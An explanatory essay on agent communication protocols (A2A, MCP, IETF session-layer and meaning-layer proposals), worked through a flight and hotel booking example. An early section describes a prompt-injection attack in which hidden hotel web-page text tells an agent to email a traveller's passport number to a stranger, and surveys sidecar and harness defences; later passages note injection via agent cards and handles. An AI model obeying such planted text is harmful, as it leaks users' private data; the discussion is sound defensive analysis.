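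The test also applies to a current proposal to move functions down the stack. *Agentic Communication Networks* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that networks recognise agents as entities with their own identity, authority, intent and task state. It suggests, among other things, attaching an agent or task number to some packets so that network equipment can treat them accordingly. The network would read only information that agents deliberately expose, not private content.

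That makes the information a label, much like "ADV:", and the label alone doesn't show whether the traveller wanted the flight. A partial version might still help operators prioritise urgent traffic or contain a flood of requests, and Clark and Blumenthal agree that some floods can be stopped only inside the network. But operators along the route would have to pay for new equipment, including some with no relationship to the traveller. The case for using the network to manage traffic is therefore much stronger than the case for using it to assess intent.

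### What is the end when text can mislead the endpoint?

The 1984 paper assumes that a computer at the end will calculate a checksum reliably, but an agent is less dependable. Suppose a hotel's web page contains hidden text telling any visiting agent to email the guest's passport number to a stranger "to hold the room". This attack, called prompt injection, works because the model reads its principal's instructions and the attacker's text together. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) describes how this mixture of trusted instructions, outside data and the power to act creates risks that a model on its own does not have.

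If the agent program as a whole is the end, the end cannot reliably protect the passport number, as *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) argues. An agent that an attacker can manipulate cannot police itself, so something outside it must. The paper proposes a "sidecar", a separate program next to each agent that intercepts its messages and can allow, edit or block them, or ask the user. A control system that the agent cannot reach supplies the sidecar's rules.

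Another answer is that the end is the software around the model, which developers call the harness. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) quotes the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" from LangChain, a maker of agent software. The harness turns the model's output into actions. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the harness's permission rules, which determine which actions run automatically, which need approval and which are forbidden. A harness that can send email only to a fixed list of addresses will refuse to write to the stranger, whatever the model outputs. On this view, the function stays at the end, in the harness, because text cannot persuade the harness to break its rules.

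Tran and colleagues present their sidecar as network security, but the organisation that runs the agent also runs the sidecar, so by Clark and Blumenthal's definition the sidecar is part of that organisation's end. The two answers therefore lead to similar designs, and who controls the checking program matters more than whether it is called part of the network.

Neither program can settle every question. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) notes that structural limits hold regardless of what the model does, while classifiers that try to judge meaning work only in narrower areas. Tran and colleagues concede that an attacker could corrupt the context that the agent gives the sidecar, and that the sidecar cannot monitor data once it has left the company. The sidecar can keep the passport number away from unapproved addresses, but it cannot stop an approved hotel from misusing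 it. Their claim that the design leaves no part of the job to be completed elsewhere therefore seems too strong.

The human principal is the endpoint in the original sense of the term. Saltzer and colleagues treat the two people on a phone call as the real endpoints, and Clark and Blumenthal call the computers "just their agents". Only the traveller knows whether a particular hotel should have the passport number. If the traveller is the endpoint, the harness is an intermediary, and its rules are a partial check that saves the traveller from answering the same question repeatedly.

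Asking the traveller has drawbacks. Blumenthal and Clark observe that if the human is the endpoint for spam, the system has worked correctly when the spam arrives and the human deletes it. Moors warns against making people solely responsible for menial checks. Asking also requires what Clark and Blumenthal call a trusted path, which means that what the person sees on the screen must be what the trusted service put there. If a misled model writes the question, the question might read "Send your details to the hotel?" and leave out the stranger's address. Ordinary code should therefore fill in the address and carry the answer back.

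The airline or hotel on the other side of a trust boundary can't see any of this machinery. *HarnessRisk* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and harness on 128 simulated workflows and found that the models' safety ranking could change substantially between harnesses. So even if the hotel learns which model the travel company uses, it still knows little about how safely the agent will behave.

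## How MCP and A2A work

The airline sees only the messages that the travel company's agent sends, and A2A sets the form of those messages. The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* assumes that agents are opaque, meaning that neither side shows the other its model, memory, tools or plans. MCP instead connects an agent to tools and data. The maintainers of A2A froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026, and the current version of MCP dates from 28 July 2026.

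### Booking the flight over A2A

The travel company's agent starts by fetching the airline's agent card, the file that describes the airline's agent. The usual address is the airline's domain followed by `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. A shortened card might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Airline booking agent",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {"url": "https://agents.airline.example/grpc",
     "protocolBinding": "GRPC", "protocolVersion": "1.0"},
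    {"url": "https://agents.airline.example/rest",
     "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON", "protocolVersion": "1.0"}
  ],
  "capabilities": {"streaming": true, "pushNotifications": true},
  "skills": [{"id": "book-flight", "name": "Book a flight"}]
}
```

A full card also describes each skill and lists the accepted ways to log in. Each entry under `supportedInterfaces` names a binding, which is one way of writing A2A's operations as actual messages. JSON-RPC puts the name of the operation and its inputs into a JSON object. gRPC uses a compact binary format. HTTP with JSON gives each task its own web address, in the REST style. An agent that offers several bindings must provide the same functions through all of them, and the client takes the first one on the list that it supports. The travel company's agent does not support gRPC, so it uses the second entry:

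```
POST /rest/message:send
A2A-Version: 1.0

{"message": {"messageId": "trip-17-a", "role": "ROLE_USER",
  "parts": [{"text": "One return flight, Chicago to New York,
             out early on 8 December, back on 9 December"}]}}
```

The slightly misleading label `ROLE_USER` means only that the message came from the client, which here is another company's agent. The airline cannot conclude from it that a person wrote or approved the text.

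The airline's agent may answer a simple question with a single message. For anything longer it creates a task, with an identifier and a state:

```json
{"task": {"id": "task-88", "contextId": "ctx-17",
  "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
    "message": {"role": "ROLE_AGENT",
      "parts": [{"text": "LaGuardia is $420 and Newark is $365.
                 Which do you want?"}]}}}}
```

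The specification contradicts itself on when this reply should arrive. One passage requires the operation to return immediately, but in another it waits by default until the task ends or needs something from the client. In *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, Ghumare (2026) treats waiting as the default and suspects it causes many of the gateway timeouts people see. A client can set `returnImmediately` to avoid the wait.

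A task has nine possible states:

| State | Meaning for the flight |
|---|---|
| Submitted | The airline's agent has acknowledged the request |
| Working | It is searching for or booking seats |
| Input required | It needs an answer, such as the choice of airport |
| Authorisation required | It needs a login or someone's approval |
| Completed | The booking has gone through |
| Failed | Something went wrong |
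| Cancelled | The booking stopped at the client's request |
| Rejected | The airline's agent declined the job |
| Unspecified | The state is unknown |

Yuan and colleagues object that current protocols would deliver "Book a flight to Springfield" with no built-in way to settle which Springfield is meant. This is a little harsh on A2A, because its "input required" state gives agents a standard way to ask, and the specification's flight example uses it to request the departure city and destination. But A2A doesn't require an agent to notice the ambiguity, so an airline's agent that picks Newark without asking has still followed the protocol.

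The travel company's agent sends the answer in a new message that quotes `task-88`. When the booking is done, the result comes back as an artifact, A2A's term for the output of a task:

```json
{"task": {"id": "task-88",
  "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED"},
  "artifacts": [{"artifactId": "a-1", "name": "Booking",
    "parts": [{"data": {"bookingCode": "K7QX2M", "priceUsd": 420}}]}]}}
```

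The booking code belongs in the artifact because, under A2A, clients should not rely on messages for critical information. An agent does not have to keep every message in the task's history, and a client that loses its connection may miss some.

A2A offers weaker protection against duplicate requests. Every message carries a `messageId`, which agents "may" use to identify a retry, but they don't have to. A compliant airline could still book two seats, so the two companies would have to agree on stricter behaviour themselves.

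A task accepts no more messages once it has ended. A traveller who then wants a later flight needs a new task, which can share the old task's `contextId` to link the two. Cancelling a task doesn't guarantee a refund, because the airline's agent will try to stop a task in progress but returns an error if the task has already finished.

### Waiting for an answer

Suppose the cheaper fare is sold out and the airline puts the traveller on a waiting list overnight. To find out what happened, the travel company's agent can poll, which means periodically asking for the task's state. Polling works through almost any firewall but wastes requests. The agent can also open a stream, a connection on which the airline's agent sends each update as it occurs.

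For an overnight wait, a push notification is probably better. The travel company gives the airline a web address, called a webhook, and the airline's agent sends an HTTP request there when the task changes. The agent must try to send each notice at least once and may retry, so the same notice can arrive twice. A malicious client could supply an address inside the airline's network and use the agent to reach machines that outsiders cannot, so A2A advises agents to reject private addresses.

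### A spending limit as an extension

Extensions let companies add to A2A without changing the core protocol. Each has a web address as its name. An agent lists the extensions it supports on its card, and a client names the ones it wants in the `A2A-Extensions` header.

The travel company's agent might use an extension to send the flight budget as an exact number rather than as a phrase in a message. If the airline's agent doesn't support the extension, it ignores it by default and proceeds, so the budget limit could be lost without an error. The airline can mark an extension as required on its own card, but the travel company's agent, as the client, has no equivalent flag. To prevent the loss, it has to check the card first and not send the request if the extension is missing.

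### What changed between 0.3 and 1.0

Version 1.0 broke most software written for 0.3. The main differences in the messages, drawn from the specification and the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, the second part of Ghumare's guide, are these:

| | Version 0.3 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses on the card | `url` | `supportedInterfaces`, in order of preference |
| JSON-RPC name for sending a message | `message/send` | `SendMessage` |
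| A task in progress | `working` | `TASK_STATE_WORKING` |
| A piece of text | `{"kind": "text", "text": "Hello"}` | `{"text": "Hello"}` |
| A progress update | `{"kind": "status-update", ...}` | `{"statusUpdate": {...}}` |

Version 1.0 removed the `kind` label because the field's name already shows what it holds. It also added an operation for listing tasks, so a client that has lost its task identifiers can recover its work.

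These changes are small, but ordinary code reads these fields and fails on an unfamiliar name. A language model would easily infer that `working` and `TASK_STATE_WORKING` mean the same thing, but this does little to ease upgrades at this level because the code usually reads the fields before a model does.

A client states its version in the `A2A-Version` header, and an agent must treat a missing header as 0.3. To serve both old and new clients, an agent lists an interface for each version on its card. The versions may overlap for a while. The official JavaScript software reached 1.0 only on 22 July 2026, four months after the freeze, and Corti, which sells AI services for healthcare, still offered version 0.3 on its first-generation interface that month.

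### MCP's clients, servers, tools and resources

In MCP, the host is the application that runs the model. It creates a separate client for each server it uses and, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) architecture page, keeps the servers apart from one another. A server can be a program on the same machine or a service across the Internet. It offers tools, which are functions the model can call, and resources, which are data the model can read. It can also offer prompts, which are templates for instructions.

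The airline's agent might use one MCP server for the reservation system, with tools such as `hold_seat` and `confirm_booking`, and a second that supplies the fare rules as a resource. The travel company doesn't see these servers or how the agent uses them.

Until July 2026, an MCP client had to begin with a handshake in which the two sides agreed on a version and listed their capabilities. The server could then issue a session identifier, which the client had to include in every later request. The new version removes both. A call to hold a seat now looks roughly like this:

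```
POST /mcp
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: hold_seat

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "hold_seat",
   "arguments": {"flight": "XY412", "date": "2026-12-08"},
   "_meta": {"io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
     {"name": "airline-agent", "version": "1.0"}}}}
```

Each request carries the version, the client's identity and its capabilities. A client can send an optional `server/discover` request to check what a server can do before calling it.

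### What MCP gained by dropping sessions

A busy service runs as several identical copies, and a load balancer shares requests among them. Suppose the airline runs five copies of its reservation server and a client's session is on copy 2. If the load balancer sends the next request to copy 4, the request fails because that copy has no record of the session. Previously, operators had to send each client back to the same copy every time or give all the copies a shared store of sessions. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, any copy can answer any request in the new version, so a simple load balancer that takes the copies in turn is enough. The airline can also add or replace copies without moving sessions.

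This resembles the choice of datagrams over virtual circuits in the 1970s. Each message is slightly larger because it repeats information, but the systems between sender and receiver store less information.

After `hold_seat`, something still has to record which seat the agent is holding. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) tells servers to use a handle, an identifier that the server creates and the client passes back as an ordinary argument. `hold_seat` might return `H-204`, which the model passes to `confirm_booking`. MCP's maintainers found that this works better than a hidden session because the model can see the handle and carry it from one tool to another.

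It also makes the model responsible for keeping track of handles. A model serving two travellers could confirm the wrong hold, and injected text could cause it to try another customer's handle. The server should therefore check on every call that the handle belongs to the logged-in customer. The old session identifier needed similar care, but ordinary code managed it.

Servers used to need an open connection to ask the client a question in the middle of a call. Now the server replies that it needs input and lists its questions, and the client repeats the original call with the answers attached. Supabase, a database company whose MCP server already ran without sessions, plans to use this to ask for confirmation of a new project's cost or of a query that would delete data. Since the same call arrives twice, a server must not act on it the first time.

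The `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers partly fix a problem that SOAP had. A gateway can now tell `hold_seat` from `confirm_booking` without reading the message body, and can block or count calls by tool, but it must still read the body to find the ticket price. A gateway that trusts the headers also depends on the server to reject any request whose header and body name different tools.

The same release set up a formal framework for extensions so the core protocol can stay small. Long-running tasks moved from the core to an extension, in which the client polls for progress. The lists of tools and resources no longer vary between connections, and they come with an expiry time so clients can store them. Features the maintainers want to retire will keep working for at least twelve months.

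A2A did not make the same change. Each A2A request can stand alone as an HTTP message, but the airline's agent still has to store task 88 until the task ends. If the airline runs several copies of the agent, all the copies need access to the same tasks.

### Where the OSI layers fit badly

Both protocols run inside or above HTTP, which OSI would put in layer 7, so nearly everything they do belongs to the application layer by position. Their functions, however, match a wider range of OSI layers.

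| Function | A2A | MCP | Closest OSI layer | Where the fit fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the work | Messages, tasks and artifacts | Tools, resources and prompts | 7, application | The fields have fixed formats, but a model has to interpret the text in them |
| Learning what the other side offers | Agent card | `server/discover` and lists of tools | 7, application | The client may do this well before the exchange, or through a third party |
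| Encoding data | JSON or a binary format | JSON | 6, presentation | HTTP, a layer 7 protocol, carries the encoded data |
| Keeping track of a dialogue | Task and context identifiers | Handles | 5, session | The state outlasts connections and travels inside application data |
| Reporting progress | Polling, streams and webhooks | Polling and streams | 5, session | A webhook makes the original server act as a client |
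| Delivering data | HTTP over TCP | HTTP over TCP, or a local link between programs | 4, transport, and below | Neither protocol does this itself |

The biggest problem with mapping these protocols onto OSI is the order of the layers. In OSI, the session layer sits below the presentation layer and serves it, but A2A puts the task identifier in the JSON inside an HTTP message, so session information is mixed with the rest of the content. OSI is a useful checklist of the jobs involved in communication, but it does not show where A2A or MCP does them.

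The A2A specification has three layers of its own: a data model, a set of operations and the bindings. They organize the specification rather than the messages, since no layer adds a header to the one above. This separation lets someone write a new binding without redefining what a task is. EMQX's *Specification*, still at version 0.1, defines such a binding for MQTT, a messaging protocol in which all traffic goes through a central broker.

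A2A's independence from HTTP is incomplete, however, because push notifications always use plain HTTP, even from an agent that otherwise uses gRPC.

### Is MCP vertical and A2A horizontal?

*A2A vs MCP* repeats the common summary that MCP is vertical and A2A is horizontal. This fairly describes what each protocol was built for, but it fails as a claim about layers when someone offers an agent as a tool.

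Suppose the travel company wants to use the hotel's agent. The hotel can publish an agent card and accept tasks over A2A. It can also put the same agent behind an MCP server with a tool called `book_room`. According to Docker's *A2A mode*, developers can offer an agent built with Docker's cagent in either way. A library documented on Docs.rs converts between the two protocols, turning A2A skills into MCP tools and finished tasks into tool results. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* acknowledged in 2025 that an agent could offer some of its skills as MCP tools, but argued that A2A remains better for long, flexible exchanges.

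That argument is weaker now that an MCP server can request input partway through a call and run long tasks through an extension. MCP is also used between companies. In advertising, agents buy and sell on behalf of different firms, and *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the reference agents from IAB Tech Lab, an industry standards group, use MCP as the main route and A2A for conversational queries.

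Neither protocol sits above the other, since both can run over HTTP and neither needs the other's service. The more useful distinction is how open-ended the request is. A `book_room` tool that takes a date and a maximum price gives the travel company's gateway specific values to check. If the hotel instead offers an `ask_hotel_agent` tool that takes any text, the protocol is still MCP, but the user is permitting tasks that nobody has listed in advance, as with an A2A agent.

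### Finding an agent

Everything so far assumes that the travel company already knows the airline's domain. On the Internet, finding an address is a separate function with its own protocol, the Domain Name System (DNS). In the early ARPANET, each computer kept a copy of a central file listing every other computer. The file became unmanageable as the network grew, and from 1983 DNS replaced it with a distributed directory in which the owner of a domain is responsible for its records. Browsers, email programs and agents all use this directory, so their protocols didn't have to include one.

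DNS finds the address for a name. It does not help someone who wants "an airline that flies to New York on Tuesday" but has no name to look up, and it does not describe what the machine at an address can do.

Each owner publishes an agent card describing its agent, and clients may keep a copy for a while, as with DNS records. Because owners write their own cards, the claims in them may be false. Corti's first-generation card, for example, advertised streaming although the interface had no streaming endpoint. This looks like an honest mistake, which Corti disclosed in its documentation, but a dishonest airline could just as easily claim to be the cheapest and most reliable. An owner may sign its card, which shows who published it and that nobody has altered it, but not that its claims are true. Another company's model may also read the card when choosing an agent, so the card could be used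 for prompt injection.

A client can find agents it doesn't already know by querying a registry, which is a catalogue of agents. Whoever runs the registry can check entries before listing them. A large company might keep a registry of approved suppliers and forbid its agents to look elsewhere. But A2A does not define a standard way to query a registry, so a client written for one may not work with another.

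Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), a specification launched in the summer of 2026, is meant to be a separate shared standard for discovery. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) reports that people from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, wrote it, and that eight other companies contributed. Branscombe points out that whoever controls how people find services can influence which ones they find. The airline controls only its own description through its agent card, but the operator of a popular search service could put one airline first for thousands of travel agents, much as a web search engine can. Companies therefore have commercial reasons to compete over discovery, even if they agree on everything that happens afterwards.

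### Other protocols

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP), a community project, lets agents find and identify each other without a central authority and negotiate which protocol to use. SLIM, from the AGNTCY project that Cisco started, works at a lower layer. It carries messages for protocols such as A2A and MCP, including group messages, and can encrypt them so that the machines forwarding them cannot read them.

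Ecma International, the body that standardises JavaScript, published its Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP) in December 2025. NLIP defines a common message format for ordinary language and other content, and leaves more of the interpretation to the agents.

IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025, and A2A joined MCP under the same foundation a year later.

### How many people use them

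MCP has larger adoption figures than A2A. On 28 July 2026 its maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month across its four main software kits, and more than a billion total downloads each for the TypeScript and Python kits. Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated systems often fetch the same software each time they build or test a program. Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, gave a figure closer to actual use in the same announcement, saying that agents made nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries.

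For A2A, the available figures mostly measure interest. In August 2026, Ghumare counted roughly 25,000 GitHub stars, which developers use to bookmark or endorse a project, and more than 150 supporting organisations. Google Cloud, Amazon and Microsoft all offer A2A on their agent platforms. But on 12 November 2026, Rijo reported that only 5 of 22 AI firms actually used it. The group is small and may not represent the airlines and hotels A2A is meant to connect. Still, the gap between interest and use is plausible, since a company can endorse a protocol, or sell a platform that supports it, without using it for its own agents.

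## Proposals for new session and meaning layers

On 23 July 2026, five days before MCP dropped its sessions, engineers met at the IETF in Vienna to discuss putting a session layer underneath it. Their effort, agentproto, would give MCP, A2A and other protocols a common way to keep track of long conversations. Fleming and colleagues instead want new layers to make sure that two agents mean the same thing by the same words.

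### What a session layer would do

In *Agent Communication Protocols*, Krishnan (2026) requested the Vienna meeting on behalf of nine engineers, including himself. They want a protocol that creates and maintains long-lived sessions between agents, or between agents and tools. It would sit below MCP and A2A and above transport protocols such as QUIC, and a session would continue even if the underlying connection failed.

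One reason is that a single conversation can mix several kinds of data. *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026), the proponents' IETF slides, describes a medical agent that receives video of a patient's symptoms, asks questions aloud and fills in a form. Speech has to arrive almost at once, a chat message can take slightly longer, and a large file can wait but has to arrive complete. If the patient says "stop" during a large transfer, that instruction has to arrive ahead of the rest of the file.

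The other reason is that tasks can last for hours or days. An agent may pause for someone's approval, lose its connection, or crash and restart. Hesham Moussa and Arashmid Akhavain of Huawei want the session layer to help a restarted agent recover its context, let a person rejoin after a dropped call, detect endless loops, and stop one failed subtask from disrupting the rest.

The proponents' main example is a business trip on which the user says "cancel the hotel, keep the flight". Suppose the user says this to the personal agent, which has given the travel company one task for the whole trip. A2A's cancel operation would stop that entire task, so the personal agent has to send the instruction in ordinary language. The travel company's agent then has to work out that it should cancel its task with the hotel and keep its task with the airline.

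*AI Agent Interoperable Protocol Framework (AIPF)* (Sarker, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), a draft by four of the proponents and a colleague, sets out what a better cancellation would need. It should specify its scope, such as one call, a subtask with everything delegated under it, or a whole session. Repeating it should have no further effect. The receiving agent should report whether the work stopped, had already finished, or included something it could not undo, such as a non-refundable room booking. The cancellation should also reach any agent further down the chain still working on the hotel booking.

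The hotel and the travel company have to agree on these rules. If the hotel's agent simply closes the connection, the travel company cannot tell whether it will have to pay for the room.

In a harder case from a backup slide, the user asks for a trip to three cities and then says to book only two, "for the same period of time". The agents have to work out which bookings exist, what has been paid and whether any refunds are due. A session layer could link all the bookings to the original request. But most of the answers are in the airlines' and hotels' records, and a protocol can't determine which city to drop if the user doesn't say.

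### What HTTP, WebSocket, QUIC and MoQ lack

The proponents argue that no existing protocol does everything needed. The protocols they discuss include WebSocket, which keeps a connection open so that both sides can send at any time, and Media over QUIC (MoQ), which distributes live audio and video by letting receivers subscribe to streams that senders publish.

| Protocol | What it offers | What it lacks for this job |
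|---|---|---|
| HTTP | Requests and replies that nearly all software supports | A standard way to start, resume and end a session |
| WebSocket | Messages in both directions over one connection | Separate streams, priorities, and a way to close one part and keep the rest |
| QUIC | Independent streams on a connection that can survive a change of network | A record of the tasks and permissions that the connection serves |
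| MoQ | Fast delivery of live media to one or many receivers | Any concept of an agent, and a way for agents to control each other's work |

The slides' verdict that HTTP "can't do this" is too strong, since A2A already keeps track of tasks over HTTP with its own identifiers.

The case is better for live speech mixed with other data. Liu and Krishnan (2026) object in *Agent Protocol over MoQ* that protocols such as HTTP/2 either hold up later data behind a lost packet or have no built-in support for real-time media. By the placement test, the fix belongs in the transport, because transport software decides which data leaves first. The need isn't specific to AI, however. George Fletcher, who attended the Vienna session, thought the proposal sounded like a way to tie several transports into one logical whole, which a video-conferencing company might also want.

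In *PACE*, Nandakumar and Jennings (2026) propose a session protocol over MoQ that manages the start and end of sessions, mixed media, agents' identities and delegated permission. Their earlier draft, *MOQ Transport for Agent Protocols* (2026), only maps requests, replies and streams onto MoQ's publishing and subscribing. The IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* document list had 12 related drafts by late July, six of them about MoQ. Liu and Krishnan let their draft expire in September.

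### The objections in Vienna

The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) record support for forming a group but not for the scope as written. A co-chair used an AI agent to compile these draft minutes from notes, slides and the chat, so some attributions may change.

Mark Nottingham asked why it would be better to build context management into the protocol than to leave it to the endpoints. The minutes record no direct answer. The end-to-end argument supports leaving several of the proponents' requirements to the endpoints. If the travel company's agent crashes, only the company's own storage can restore the agent's memory. A2A already lets a restarted agent list its tasks, so it can find out what it had asked the airline to do.

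The slides partly answer this, though, by arguing that MCP, A2A and AGNTCY each handle context differently, which leads to fragmentation without a standard. The hotel and the travel company are both endpoints, and neither can decide alone what a partial cancellation means. So the endpoints can handle context themselves, but they need common rules for doing so. Those rules could go into A2A rather than a separate layer.

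Richard Barnes suspected that this was an application problem, not a protocol problem. He asked for an example of such a session layer working in a more stable setting, and noted that none of DNS, HTTP, SMTP (email), SSH (remote login) and IPsec (IP packet encryption) supports pausing and resuming. OSI's session layer was meant to resume a dialogue after a break, but the Internet succeeded without a separate layer for this, which if anything supports Barnes's view.

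Others offered partial precedents. Ted Hardie mentioned SIP, which sets up Internet phone calls, and WebRTC, which carries calls in web browsers, but said they manage sessions mostly at the start. Brian Trammell described how a company's internal services attach an identifier to each call so engineers can trace a request across services. This works in closed systems but not in open ones, where services have different owners. Trammell thought agents were "just programs talking to each other", and that the new element was how quickly their connections form and change. He wanted the group to find the smallest set of functions this requires.

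Maxwell Gerber asked how a session layer would fit with MCP, which was about to remove its own sessions. He later wondered if he had read too much into the word "session". Thomas McCarthy-Howe replied that MCP's statelessness doesn't affect a layer beneath it. That is right in principle, since HTTP is stateless but runs over TCP, which keeps state for every connection.

A new session layer could bring back the problem that led MCP's maintainers to drop sessions, which tied each client to one copy of a server. Jonathan Rosenberg answered that a protocol can offer sessions and still let operators add copies freely, and he took MCP's trouble with sessions as evidence that a new protocol is needed. He may be right on the first point, because each message could carry a pointer to stored state that every copy can read. But MCP's handles already work roughly this way without a new layer.

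The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are looking at the same need. On 4 August 2026 the project chartered a working group on agents. The group plans to stabilise the extension for long-running tasks, move it back into the core protocol, and use prototypes to judge whether agents need anything more. One permitted outcome is a document explaining that MCP's existing features are sufficient.

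### From sessions to context

Parisa Foroughi said that A2A already has identifiers for tasks, artifacts, and the context shared by agents working towards the same objective. She asked what else mattered besides a shared identity. Trammell replied that the group could define what the context identifier means and let A2A use the definition. In the flight booking, the airline's agent returned `ctx-17`, but the identifier doesn't specify whether the hotel's agent should receive it too, or what the hotel should do with it if the trip changes. Under Trammell's suggestion, a page or two of rules would specify both.

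Hardie proposed dropping the idea of a session layer. He saw the problem as moving context between several parties, across trust boundaries and across text, voice and video. SIP and WebRTC mainly connect two endpoints, but an agent's context has to follow the user across devices and over time. He suggested a signalling protocol for "context propagation", which would arrange and manage the movement of context and leave the rest to other protocols. He thought this would also reassure the developers of MCP and A2A that the IETF did not want to replace their work.

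Rosenberg accepted the change and described a protocol that could start a context, add speech or text to it, pause it and resume it on another device. Trammell worried about the name, because AI researchers already use "context" for the text in a model's input.

A protocol that is good at passing context along could tell the airline why the traveller needs to be home by Wednesday, since the context might include the reason. Cullen Jennings suggested splitting the context into parts, with separate access permissions for each agent. Artur Hecker thought the protocol should carry at most some basic information and pointers to blocks of data that it does not interpret, because otherwise the group would never finish. Under that design, the airline would receive a reference to the trip and could fetch only the parts it had permission to read.

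Hardie also warned against confusing a token that shows which trip a message relates to with one that authorises an action. If a hotel accepted the first as authorisation, anyone who learned the trip's identifier could change the booking. Stephen Farrell, who was more pessimistic, expected the authorisation information that agents pass along to be very complicated. He saw no proof that anyone could handle it safely, and suggested waiting until someone had built a working example.

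### Layers 8 and 9

The airline's agent may misunderstand context even if it arrives intact. Fleming and colleagues address this with layer 8, for the structure of messages, and layer 9, for their meaning.

Layer 8 has a standard envelope, a registry of speech acts such as `REQUEST`, `REFUSE` and `COUNTER_PROPOSE`, and a set of exchange patterns, including one-to-one requests and group discussions. The speech acts revive an idea from FIPA-ACL. Fleming and colleagues acknowledge that A2A, MCP and SLIM already provide much of this layer. A common registry could still be useful, because a gateway could distinguish a question about a fare from an order for a ticket without interpreting the text. But if a language model chooses the label and confuses a question with an order, it will probably choose the wrong label.

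Layer 9 is more original. It depends on a "shared context", a machine-readable definition of the terms and tasks in some field, with a version number. (This is a vocabulary, unlike the context in Hardie's proposal, which is information about one particular trip.) In the travel context, booking a flight requires an origin code, a destination code and a date. The layer then works like this:

1. **Handshake.** One agent lists the contexts it supports, such as `urn:contexts:travel:v2.1`. The other picks one that it also supports, and the first confirms the choice. Both can reuse it for later messages.
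2. **Grounding.** The sender's layer 9 software matches the words of a request to the fields in the definition.
3. **Validation.** The receiver's layer 9 software checks the content against the definition before the main model starts work.
4. **Clarification.** If a term is undefined or has several meanings, the software sends a formal query about that field. The agents can add the agreed meaning to the shared context.

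For the request "I need a flight to New York for next Tuesday from LAX", grounding produces this:

```
origin_code   LAX
date          2025-11-04
dest_code     ambiguous: "New York"
```

The software therefore sends a query naming `dest_code` and the value "New York". The answer might be LaGuardia, but if the personal agent doesn't know which airport the traveller prefers, it still has to ask.

The layer can catch a missing or unrecognised value, but it may accept a valid date in the wrong week, because any well-formed date fits the definition. Fleming and colleagues give "next Tuesday" as a phrase that an agent might misread, yet in their example it becomes 4 November without a query.

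The handshake improves on FIPA-ACL, which could only name a vocabulary, but it can only find a vocabulary that both agents already have. Someone still has to write the travel context and keep it up to date. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AONA*, complain that proposals for new layers tend to lack plans for deployment and governance. Their own design has four layers and a worldwide system of servers that would, among other things, keep a common set of categories synchronised. This would give the vocabularies an operator, though rival airlines might not accept it.

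### Testing layer 9

Fleming and colleagues tested grounding and clarification on two existing datasets. AmbigNQ contains general-knowledge questions, some of which have several valid readings. A question might ask when a film came out without naming the country. They used 1,172 ambiguous questions and 830 clear ones. The Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset (SGD) contains conversations in which people book services. They used 330 flight requests from it, each with three free-text fields and a choice of eight airlines. They counted 57 of these requests as ambiguous because the choice of airline was unresolved.

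They compared three methods:

- **Guess** makes one attempt with no chance to ask.
- **Clarify** lets the model decide whether to ask a question in ordinary language first.
- **SemanticStack**, their version of layer 9, gives the model a schema that lists the candidate values. The model marks each field as grounded, ambiguous or missing, and the software sends one query for each unresolved field.

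The models were Claude Sonnet and Gemma, which is substantially weaker. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of model calls per item in brackets.

| Test | Guess | Clarify | SemanticStack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ ambiguous, Sonnet | 35% (1.00) | 44% (1.10) | 52% (2.00) |
| AmbigNQ ambiguous, Gemma | 25% (1.00) | 28% (1.31) | 38% (2.00) |
| AmbigNQ clear, Sonnet | 69% (1.00) | 73% (1.01) | 69% (1.00) |
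| AmbigNQ clear, Gemma | 50% (1.00) | 50% (1.24) | 50% (1.00) |
| SGD ambiguous, Sonnet | 0% (1.00) | 67% (2.93) | 72% (1.00) |
| SGD ambiguous, Gemma | 16% (1.00) | 75% (3.00) | 88% (1.00) |
| SGD clear, Sonnet | 23% (1.00) | 33% (1.96) | 66% (1.00) |
| SGD clear, Gemma | 29% (1.00) | 52% (2.07) | 86% (1.00) |

SemanticStack beat Clarify by 5 to 13 percentage points on ambiguous items. For Sonnet on SGD, 5 points amounts to about three bookings out of 57. Fleming and colleagues emphasise the larger lead over guessing, 13 to 72 points, but guessing is a weak baseline because no model can reliably guess an unstated airline preference.

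On AmbigNQ, Sonnet averaged only 1.10 calls with Clarify, so it rarely asked anything. With SemanticStack it made two calls for ambiguous questions and one for clear ones, which suggests that it recognised nearly all the ambiguous ones. The list of candidate readings probably made this easy. An airline can list New York's airports in advance, but nobody can list the possible readings of every question a person might ask.

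To find out how much the schema mattered, Fleming and colleagues ran the same procedure with Sonnet but removed the candidate values. They used all the SGD items and a sample of 300 from AmbigNQ. Accuracy on ambiguous AmbigNQ questions fell from 51% to 35%, close to the 33% for guessing, and the model began to make a second call on clear questions. On SGD, where a model doesn't need a list of airlines to notice that a customer hasn't named one, accuracy stayed at 72% for ambiguous requests and moved from 66% to 67% for clear ones.

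The ablation weakens the case for a separate meaning layer in bookings. Most of the benefit on SGD came from checking each required field and asking about any gaps. Agents can already do that asking through A2A's "input required" state or MCP's questions during a call. An A2A extension could define the required fields for flight bookings and oblige agents to ask about missing ones. The airline would list the extension on its agent card and the travel company would select it, which would also cover most of the handshake.

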